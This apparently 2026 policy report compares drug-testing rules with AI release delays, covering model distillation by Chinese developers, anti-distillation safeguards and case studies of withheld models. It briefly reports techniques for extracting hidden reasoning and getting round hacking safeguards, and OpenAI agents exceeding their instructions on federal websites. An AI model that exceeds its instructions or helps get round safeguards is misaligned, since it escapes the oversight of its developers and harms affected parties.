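Generic makers, who sell exact copies of a drug, don't have to repeat the innovator's trials, but patents and *data exclusivity* delay them. A patent lasts 20 years from filing and usually covers the molecule, so a rival with a different molecule can still compete, as Zantac did with Tagamet. Data exclusivity stops a generic maker from relying on the innovator's trial results for a fixed period. For a new chemical drug in the United States, the FDA generally doesn't accept an application that relies on those results until five years after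 it approved the original. For biological drugs, which companies make with living cells, it can't approve a copy for 12 years. Both periods start at approval, so longer testing doesn't shorten them.

Time spent on testing does use up the patent. To make up for this, the Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act of 1984, the law that also made it easier to sell generics, lets a company extend one patent per drug. The extension in years is

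min(T/2 + R, 5, 14 − P),

where T is the time in human trials, R is the time in review and P is what remains of the patent at approval. The company gets back half of its trial time and all of its review time, up to five years, but can't end up with more than 14 years of protection after approval. Only time after the grant of the patent counts, and the FDA subtracts any period in which the company didn't pursue approval diligently.

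Suppose a drug has the average times given above, so that T is 6.5 years and R is 1.5. The company filed for its patent four years before the trials and received it before they started. At approval, 12 of the patent's 20 years have passed, so P is 8. The extension is half of T plus all of R, or 4.75 years, which is within both limits. The company can sell the drug under patent for 12.75 years, slightly more than the average of 11 to 12 years that DiMasi and Paquette cite.

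This company would lose half a month of protected sales, or about 0.3 percent of the total, if trials took one more month. It would lose nothing from an extra month of review, because the extension would grow by a full month. After three extra months of review, the extension would reach its five-year limit, and the company would lose a month of protected sales for every further month of delay.

Generic drug makers are often slow to enter a market even when they are free to sell. *Time to Marketing of Generic Drugs After Patent Expiration in Canada* covers 121 drugs whose patents had expired, 92 of which had no generic competitor. The other 29 first faced generic competition an average of 9.6 years after their launch, about a year and a half after their patents expired.

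Testing can also make a product easier to sell, because buyers learn whether it works. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared medical devices in the United States and the European Union and found signs that the stricter American tests gave buyers valuable information. In their economic model, the American rules came close to the best balance between providing that information and avoiding delay, and Europe would have gained from more testing.

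### What happens when reviewers hurry

In 1992, Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency promised to decide on 90 percent of applications by a deadline, which is now 10 months for standard drugs and 6 for priority ones. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

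In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that approvals then began to bunch just before the deadlines. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. They also followed 337 drugs after approval. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons.

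FDA staff had already found mistakes in a 2008 study by Carpenter on the same question. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black-box warnings but said the agency's own records had missed many more. In the corrected figures, 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe safety problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors could greatly affect the comparison.

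The 2012 paper drew a similar reply, *Time Enough for Safety*, in which Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli cleaned the data, added factors they thought Carpenter and colleagues had overlooked, and found no reliable link between deadlines and safety. In 2017, Schick and other FDA staff studied 219 drugs in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*. The timing of an approval again made no clear difference, but priority drugs were 3.5 times as likely to receive a new black-box warning. Mezher (2017) explains in *FDA Officials* that these drugs often treat more serious illnesses, for which doctors accept more risk. Their shorter reviews may therefore not be the reason for the extra warnings.

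Other evidence is also mixed. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues found no significant difference in black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law (*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*). However, Cohen, Gurun and Li found that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that patients suffer more serious side effects from these drugs (*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, 2021). The FDA answered that December now accounts for only about 12 percent of its new-drug approvals, down from almost 40 percent in the 1980s (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*). If approvals were spread evenly over the year, December would account for about 8 percent.

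Faster review overall doesn't seem to have made drugs much more dangerous, perhaps because the fees also paid for more reviewers. It is still unclear whether last-minute approvals are riskier, because Carpenter's data had errors and his main critics work for the FDA, whose decisions are in question. AI testers may be under more pressure than FDA reviewers, because they often have days instead of months and the developer sets the launch date.

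### What AI developers lack

An AI developer can't be sure that its rivals will test for as long as it does. The American scheme of June 2026 is voluntary, so a competitor can launch while the leader is still testing. A drug company can't get ahead of its rivals by skipping required tests. Drug patents don't stop rivals from working in parallel, so common testing rules are a drug company's most important protection against them. Similar rules would give AI developers the same protection.

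AI developers also have little legal protection against imitators. A drug company can publish its molecule's exact structure and still keep generic makers out for years, but no law gives an AI developer a fixed period of exclusive sales starting when it releases a model. A government therefore has no such period to extend when testing takes longer than expected.

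## How much does distillation from released models help rivals catch up?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026). Distillation itself isn't illegal, and developers in many countries do it.

Distillation depends more on the leader's release than any other way of catching up does, because rivals must be able to query the model. It almost certainly helps Chinese developers, but there is no sound estimate of how many months it saves them.

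### From a model's answers to a rival's training data

A developer that wants to copy a skill, such as fixing software bugs, first writes thousands of prompts that call for it and sends them to a stronger model, the teacher. It then throws out the bad answers. With code, it can run each program and keep the ones that work. Finally, it trains its own model, the student, to produce the remaining answers.

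In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described distilling OpenAI's o1. They selected about 5,000 of its answers, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. They could reuse these examples without querying o1 again. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

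Distillation originally meant something more exact. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible token a probability. In the original method, the student learns to match all of these probabilities. If the teacher gives token w the probability p(w) and the student gives it q(w), training reduces

−Σ p(w) log q(w),

summed over all tokens. An outsider usually sees only the token the teacher chose, w*, and can therefore reduce only −log q(w*). If the teacher was 60 percent sure of "cat" and 30 percent sure of "dog", the student sees "cat" and never learns that "dog" was a close second. For this reason the newsletter Interconnects prefers to call today's practice training on synthetic data.

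A rival can also use the teacher to grade answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Other distillers collect tasks from the teacher and train their own model by having it attempt them.

### Skills that copy well and skills that don't

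DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 was an early demonstration of how well distillation can work. DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. DeepSeek reported in its R1 paper that one of these models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. The same small model solved only 47 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it by reinforcement learning alone.

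R1 was DeepSeek's own model, so the company could use all of the reasoning that R1 wrote before each answer. American developers now usually show customers at most a summary of their models' reasoning. Anthropic tested the effect of hiding the reasoning by training student models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. According to a Chinese news report, 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), a student that saw the full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and one that saw only summaries scored 71.8 percent. The second student still learned a good deal, despite scoring about nine points lower.

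Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, argued in Interconnects that the benefits of distillation are very uneven. A developer with no training system of its own for some skill can improve its model enormously by distilling from another. But researchers have seen many cases in which training on a particular teacher model's answers unexpectedly made the student model worse, and finding out which data help is a research problem. The best models now also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power, and another company's model can't do it instead.

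Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 seems at first to illustrate these limits well. Three American security agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compares K3 with the slightly newer Fable 5.1 on four programming tests and also gives results for Grok 4.6, an American model.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Grok 4.6 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
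|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 48.0% | 50.9% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 67.5% | 67.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 20.3% | 55.8% |

K3 matches Fable 5.1 or trails it by a few points on the first three tests, but it scores less than half as much on the hardest. Grok 4.6 shows almost exactly the same pattern, and the agencies list Grok among the models that Chinese companies copied from. Most developers may be behind on the hardest test, whether or not they distil, so K3's low score there may not mean that Moonshot could copy only the familiar skills.

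### What the accusers allege and how China replies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of sending Claude over 16 million prompts through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers.

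Lambert estimated in Interconnects that the exchanges with MiniMax and Moonshot came to 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's developers used about 20 billion for a comparable stage of training, so this was enough to make a real difference. Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect.

That judgement was fair in February, but Anthropic's figures for the following months are much higher. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists them, and the last column of the table divides each figure by the length of the period it covers.

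| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

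These counts are Anthropic's own, and no outsider has verified them. Anthropic also has an interest in the argument, because it competes with these companies and supports limits on selling chips to China. It says distillation explains progress that others take as evidence that those limits don't work.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 8, 2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They said the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying, and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

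At least one part of their account can't be right as written. They say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and an earlier model, V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the list includes Claude 3.7, which came out that February, GPT-5 from August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September. DeepSeek can't have used these to train the original R1, though it may have used them for later updates of R1 and V3. The list also leaves out o1, the model whose reasoning OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of taking.

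China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American claims as "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes. Chinese officials had been milder in private when American officials raised the matter at a meeting in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, AsiaOne reports. Alibaba did not respond when Reuters asked for comment.

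The same investigation suggests that distillation is common in China and not always secret. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In April 2025, for instance, Alibaba's researchers openly described generating training material with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But a published paper about a few thousand translated answers isn't evidence that anyone ran thousands of fake accounts.

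### How many months does it save?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously. The researcher Kyle Chan likewise testified to Congress that distillation is one of several ways Chinese developers make up for limited computing power.

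None of them offered a number. The three agencies say only that distillers have "significantly shorter" development timelines. Lambert doubted that distillation was crucial to the later stages of the Chinese companies' training, and thought its effect would be hard to measure as a time gap. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, an American think tank that wants stronger protection against distillation, concedes that benchmark scores can't separate the effects of distillation from China's own progress.

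One rough test is whether the lag grew after developers began hiding their models' reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1 in September 2024. If rivals had depended heavily on visible reasoning, they should have fallen further behind. But DeepSeek matched o1-preview within about four months. In May 2025, Recorded Future (2025), a security company, put Chinese models three to six months behind and thought the lag was shortening. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag for open models was still only about four months in early 2026. These figures are too rough to reveal a change of a month or two, but they would show a change of a year.

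Distillation may still be worth more than a month or two, because rivals found ways around the restriction. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. After January 2025, anyone could also learn from R1, which showed its reasoning in full. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the value of hiding reasoning than of the value of distillation.

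The alleged campaigns also seem to have started too late to explain most of China's progress. On Epoch's index, the best Chinese model was about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023 and only 3 points behind in January 2025, according to values that SCSP read off a chart. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least" late 2024, when most of that gap had probably already closed. The gap then widened to 9 points by November 2025, while the campaigns continued. It might have widened more without them, and earlier copying may have gone unnoticed.

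Anthropic's experiment with full and summarised reasoning gives a higher estimate. The student trained on full reasoning scored 8.6 points higher than the one trained on summaries. Anthropic's own models improved by about as much on the same test in six months of 2025, from 72.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 in May to 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. On this test, access to the full reasoning was therefore equivalent to about half a year of progress at the 2025 pace. The true saving could be larger, because even the weaker student had learned from Claude's summaries. It could also be smaller, because a developer without the full reasoning would try to make up the difference by other means. Progress has also sped up since then, so the same gain now represents fewer months.

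Kimi K3 suggests that distillation can happen late in a model's development. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and Moonshot unveiled K3 in July, when DW reported that it rivalled Fable 5 on key benchmarks. If the agencies are right about K3, Moonshot had less than eight weeks to collect Fable's answers, filter them and train on them. That is very little time to build a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so most of K3 probably existed before Fable 5 was available. Fable's answers could still have improved the final stages of training, which can matter a lot. Cognition, for example, used its own reinforcement learning to raise K3's scores by another five or six points on many tests, and released the result on September 10.

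All of this evidence is consistent with distillation saving rivals between a few weeks and half a year, though none of it rules out more. The saving is probably largest for skills where many answers can be checked, such as programming, and smallest for skills that take a model long practice of its own to learn.

### What a release delay withholds from distillers

Distillers start copying new models quickly. When Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was still watching MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If Anthropic had held that model back for a month, MiniMax would have waited a month longer for its answers. This is the best evidence that a release delay can postpone a rival's copying almost day for day, as the formula min(L, d + m) assumes.

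But a distiller keeps learning during the delay. It can question the leader's older models, so the delay withholds only what the new model does better. It can also turn to another company's model of similar quality. If a competitor releases one r months after the leader finishes its own, and distillers can use either equally well, the copying rival arrives at month

min(L, min(d, r) + m).

Suppose the rival needs three months to copy the model and would need nine to match it independently. Without a delay it catches up at month 3, and with a three-month delay at month 6. If another American company releases an equally good model after seven weeks, or 1.6 months, the rival can copy that one instead and catch up at month 4.6. The last six weeks of the leader's delay then don't slow the rival. Seven weeks is also the median time a leading model has stayed in first place, so one company's delay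 probably can't keep a capability from distillers for much longer than that. A testing rule that applied to every American developer would increase r, so delays would hold off distillers for longer.

Limiting access also keeps out most distillers. When Anthropic gave the Mythos preview only to selected companies, it knew who its customers were, so nobody could get in by opening thousands of fake accounts. A partner could still leak the model's answers or lose control of an account. Geographical limits alone are much less effective. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but resellers get around this with large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

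### Safeguards after release

Developers have also made released models harder to distil. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new measures have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. The measures mainly protect Claude's reasoning. 许 describes how they work:

- Accounts opened after August 31, 2026 can't edit the record of a conversation with the newest models, which distillers had done to coax out hidden reasoning. Older Claude models also can't read the reasoning of newer ones.
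- A two-stage filter looks for attempts to extract the reasoning, such as a request to translate it into another language. It wrongly blocks fewer than one request in a thousand.
- Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since September 24 Anthropic has charged for requests that the filter blocks.

Anthropic has also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. It says that turning distillers away has cost it meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens, and that some honest customers have had to update their software.

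OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 20, describes a similar combination of model training, filters, detection and enforcement. The three security agencies go further and recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that those answers are less useful for training.

Cutting the data rivals collect by 99 percent might reduce what they learn by much less. The Shanghai researchers built a useful training set from about 5,000 answers, and a distiller with a hundredth of Alibaba's alleged traffic would still have about 1.5 million exchanges. Anthropic can measure only the extraction it detects. Distillers can also switch to a competitor's less protected model, as they can when a company delays a release, which is why Anthropic wants other companies to adopt the same defences.

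When safeguards do slow copying, delaying a release protects less of the developer's lead. If a rival would match the model independently in six months but could copy it three months after its release, a delay of up to three months slows the rival. If safeguards make copying take five months, only the first month of delay slows the rival. A developer with good safeguards can therefore release a model promptly and keep more of its technological lead than it could without them.

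### Copying that needs no questions

Public debate often lumps distillation together with open-weight release, publication and theft, but release delays affect each of these differently.

When a developer releases an open-weight model, a rival can train it further instead of collecting its answers to train another model. Cognition did this with Kimi K3 and came within a point of Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode. Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that Cognition is one of several prominent American developers that now build products on Chinese open models. If a developer delays releasing an open-weight model, rivals can't build on it in this way until the release.

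Rivals can learn methods from published papers, but they have to carry them out with their own data and chips. Most leading Chinese developers have openly published details of their models, according to *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. A company can publish a method before, with or long after the model that uses it, so delaying the model protects the method only if the company also delays the paper.

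A thief can take a model's parameters before the developer has released anything, so a release delay gives no protection against theft.

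## What happened when AI developers held models back?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all held back models they could have released sooner. Rivals often reached a similar level during the wait, but there is little sign that they did so by studying the withheld model, which they usually couldn't use. Several developers lost users or sales. Google is the only one for which there is a good argument that waiting also weakened its technological position.

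| Model | Start of the wait | General release | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | February 14, 2019 (announced) | November 5, 2019 | 38 weeks |
| Google's LaMDA | May 18, 2021 (announced) | March 21, 2023, as Bard | 22 months |
| First Claude | Spring 2022 (trained) | March 14, 2023 | 10 to 12 months |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (trained) | March 14, 2023 | 31 weeks |
| Claude Mythos | February 24, 2026 (first internal use) | June 9, 2026, as Fable 5 | 15 weeks |
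| GPT-5.6 | June 26, 2026 (limited preview) | July 9, 2026 | 13 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 28, 2026 (shelved) | None; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November | About 7 weeks |

The lengths of these delays are only roughly comparable. Developers seldom publish when a model was ready, so the delays are measured from different stages.

### Four early cases

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a short prompt for several plausible paragraphs. The company released only a small version at first because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi writes that GPT-2 was harmless in hindsight but that the concern was highly reasonable at the time, since OpenAI did not know what effect text on demand would have. In August, two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of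 the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released its own full version in November.

OpenAI's published description of its method was enough for the graduates to copy the withheld model, GPT-2, within about six months. The copy did OpenAI little harm. GPT-2 was not a product, so OpenAI had no sales to lose, and Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large that same summer. In 2020 OpenAI took the lead with GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2.

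Google described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and demonstrated another, LaMDA, in May 2021, but it didn't release either to the general public. Chatbots sometimes make false or offensive statements, and Google's managers thought these could hurt its reputation more than a start-up's. A chatbot might also have drawn people away from the search pages where Google sells ads. Two of the engineers who worked on the chatbots, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and within about two months it had an estimated 100 million users. Google launched Bard in March 2023.

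OpenAI did not need access to LaMDA to build ChatGPT, because both depend on the transformer, which Google had already published. Google clearly lost the chatbot market to OpenAI by waiting. It may also have lost some of its technological lead. The people who left knew how to build chatbots, and in 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal with Character.AI that brought one of them, Shazeer, back. For most of 2023, Google also had nothing as good as GPT-4, but much of GPT-4's advantage probably came from how OpenAI trained it, which an earlier launch of LaMDA would not have changed.

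Anthropic trained its first Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of selling it, because it did not want to speed up the race between developers. It later explained that it had started to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, which implies that it believed Claude was ahead of anything the public could use. Claude can't have been far ahead of OpenAI's unreleased models, because OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. Claude went on sale on the same day as GPT-4, three and a half months after ChatGPT. Anthropic had given up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot, but a year later its Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4 at the top of Epoch AI's index.

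OpenAI held GPT-4 back for 31 weeks, partly so that outside experts could look for dangerous behaviour. No rival released anything as good during that time, and GPT-4 then stayed in first place for about a year. Meanwhile, OpenAI launched ChatGPT with an older model and gained users for months before GPT-4 came out. Google and Anthropic had no chatbot on general sale while they waited, which probably explains more of their lost ground than the length of their waits does.

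### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Claude Mythos is the best-documented case, because Anthropic published its test results despite not putting the model on general sale. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs during training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it set aside 24 hours to check a model's behaviour before staff could use it widely. Staff began using the model on February 24. Anthropic then found that Mythos could discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It gave this as the main reason for withholding the model. Anthropic's safety policy did not require the decision, and the company judged the risk of a catastrophe to be low.

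On April 7, Anthropic announced the preview. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access and estimated that another company would take six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after the announcement. On April 30, Britain's AISI reported that the two models were about equally good at hacking.

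| AISI test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level hacking tasks, April | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| 32-step attack on a simulated company network, April | 3 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 attempts |
| The same attack, May | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Attack on a simulated industrial control system, May | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |

The April figures come from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The May figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, for which the institute tested a newer version of Mythos.

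The differences in April are too small to put either model ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, an earlier AISI report, gave Mythos 73 percent on expert tasks, so Mythos's two scores are further apart than the two models' scores in April. OpenAI's model also varied, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that a pre-release version completed the network attack only once in ten attempts. Even the wider gap in May is weak evidence that Mythos was ahead. If the models were equally able and had nine successes in twenty attempts between them, Mythos would get six or more of the nine about 18 percent of the time. Mythos's success on the industrial system is a better sign that Anthropic had moved ahead again, and that it had kept improving Mythos while holding it back.

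OpenAI can hardly have learned any of this from Mythos. SecureBio, the biology testers, had pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, so the model was nearly finished five days before Anthropic announced the Mythos preview and opened it to partners. Training such a model takes months. OpenAI therefore clearly developed GPT-5.5 independently, and releasing Mythos in February would have given it very little time to copy Anthropic's model.

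These dates also give a rough estimate of Anthropic's technological lead. Anthropic's staff had a first version of Mythos 37 days before SecureBio received GPT-5.5. If those two versions were as capable as the ones AISI tested, the lead was at most about five weeks, and shorter if OpenAI had its version before April 2. But SecureBio tested only biology, and OpenAI may have improved the model's hacking ability afterward.

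Anthropic's lead looks much longer on a harder test. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, whereas Anthropic withheld Mythos because of what it could do to real, well-protected software. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on widely used software of that kind and reports that the model found promising flaws but could not turn them into a working critical exploit in any of the programs in their standard configuration. Experts at CAISI, the American testing centre, probed GPT-5.5's hacking skills and saw only a marginal improvement over an earlier OpenAI model.

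OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, also could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). OpenAI first announced that a coming model, Astra, might be able to do so on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), 164 days after Mythos's first internal use. The comparison is loose because Anthropic did not measure Mythos against OpenAI's threshold for critical capability, and Mythos may not have met that threshold in February.

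Anthropic's wait lasted 15 weeks, so the choice of test determines whether it was still ahead when it released Fable 5. OpenAI caught up well before then if the lead was five weeks, but not if it was five months. Anthropic's forecast was too optimistic by either test, because OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, just under five months after the April announcement.

The loss of market position is easier to see. In AISI's April comparison, the best Anthropic model on general sale was Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 48.6 percent on the expert tasks. It trailed OpenAI's product by 23 points, although the two companies' best models overall were three points apart. The 23-point gap exaggerates what OpenAI's customers could do, because the public version of GPT-5.5 refuses many hacking requests, and AISI needed six hours to find a way around those safeguards.

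### Anthropic's position after the wait

Anthropic had lost 47 days of general sales to GPT-5.5 by the time it released Fable 5 on June 9, but it had kept its technological position. Fable 5 immediately ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the next-best model, four points lower, was Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 during the wait, so its customers had new models to buy. Similarly, OpenAI's customers had ChatGPT while OpenAI was testing GPT-4.

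Three days later, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. The US government had ordered it to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer instead of trying to sort users by nationality. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that prevent misuse for hacking, which Anthropic considered a narrow problem. The law firm calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

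The order lasted until June 30. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government lifted it after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. Customers got Fable 5 back on July 1. Bove judged that this returned the companies to where they had stood before the order (*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

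A government ordered the suspension after release, so it is weak evidence of how much voluntary testing sets a developer back. It does show two ways a delay can affect a lead. The ban on foreign employees could have slowed Anthropic's research, since some of its staff lost access to the company's best model for 18 days. The suspension also kept rivals from collecting Fable 5's answers to train their own models. If Moonshot did use those answers to train Kimi K3, which it unveiled in July, the suspension left it little more than a month of access before the end of July, and that was enough to be useful.

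Anthropic was still at or near the front in the autumn, and led the Artificial Analysis index on September 1 and again in November. If holding Mythos back damaged Anthropic's ability to build later models, the damage was too small to show in these rankings, though Anthropic might otherwise have led by more.

### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still off the market. On June 26, at the government's request, it gave the three GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. It continued testing in the meantime. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three, to the public on July 9, after the administration approved a broad release, Quartz (2026) reported.

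OpenAI complied but objected in its launch announcement that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and developers. OpenAI certainly lost some sales. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result so far on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line programming. Sol might have attracted Anthropic's customers while they were waiting for Fable 5, but Fable 5 returned eight days before Sol's public launch.

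The government kept Anthropic's best model from customers for 18 days and OpenAI's for 13, so Anthropic lost only five days relative to OpenAI. Neither company could have sold its best model for long while the other's was held back. Compulsory drug testing protects a leader in the same way, by delaying its rivals too. There is no sign that a rival learned anything technical from the preview, although a partner could have shared what it saw.

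Anthropic had the top-ranked model before the preview and still did on September 1. GPT-5.6's delay therefore doesn't seem to have made OpenAI lose first place, which it didn't hold when the delay began.

### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's actions from July to November combined release delays with development pauses, so they come closest to testing whether a pause erodes a lead more than a release delay does. The first pause, a two-week halt to some training, followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), OpenAI began releasing Astra less than four weeks after its August 7 announcement about the model, starting with businesses so that they could repair weaknesses in their software.

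OpenAI had not fallen far behind when it released GPT-6 Astra after its pause. It claimed that the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, noted that the model cost the same as Fable 5 and appeared to beat it on most of the tests for which OpenAI published results. On October 27, Artificial Analysis put it one point behind Anthropic's best model.

Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) takes the less favourable view that OpenAI was no longer releasing models as quickly as its rivals. The dates partly support this. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 seven weeks after GPT-5.4, the limited preview of GPT-5.6 nine weeks after that, and the first version of GPT-6 Astra another ten weeks later. But the interval had grown by two weeks before the July pause and grew by only one more after it. That extra week could simply reflect a bigger step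 between models, since OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as a generational leap.

In the second pause, OpenAI stopped training its latest models hours after disclosing on September 25 that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI said that it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards and that it expected to have to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

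On September 28, three days after that disclosure, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The Associated Press reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters reported that the company had planned to release it in October. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so customers waited two to six weeks longer than planned for a new flagship.

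Rivals kept advancing during those weeks. On October 28, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, moving OpenAI from second place to third. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. OpenAI regained second place, behind Anthropic, after about three weeks, when Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17.

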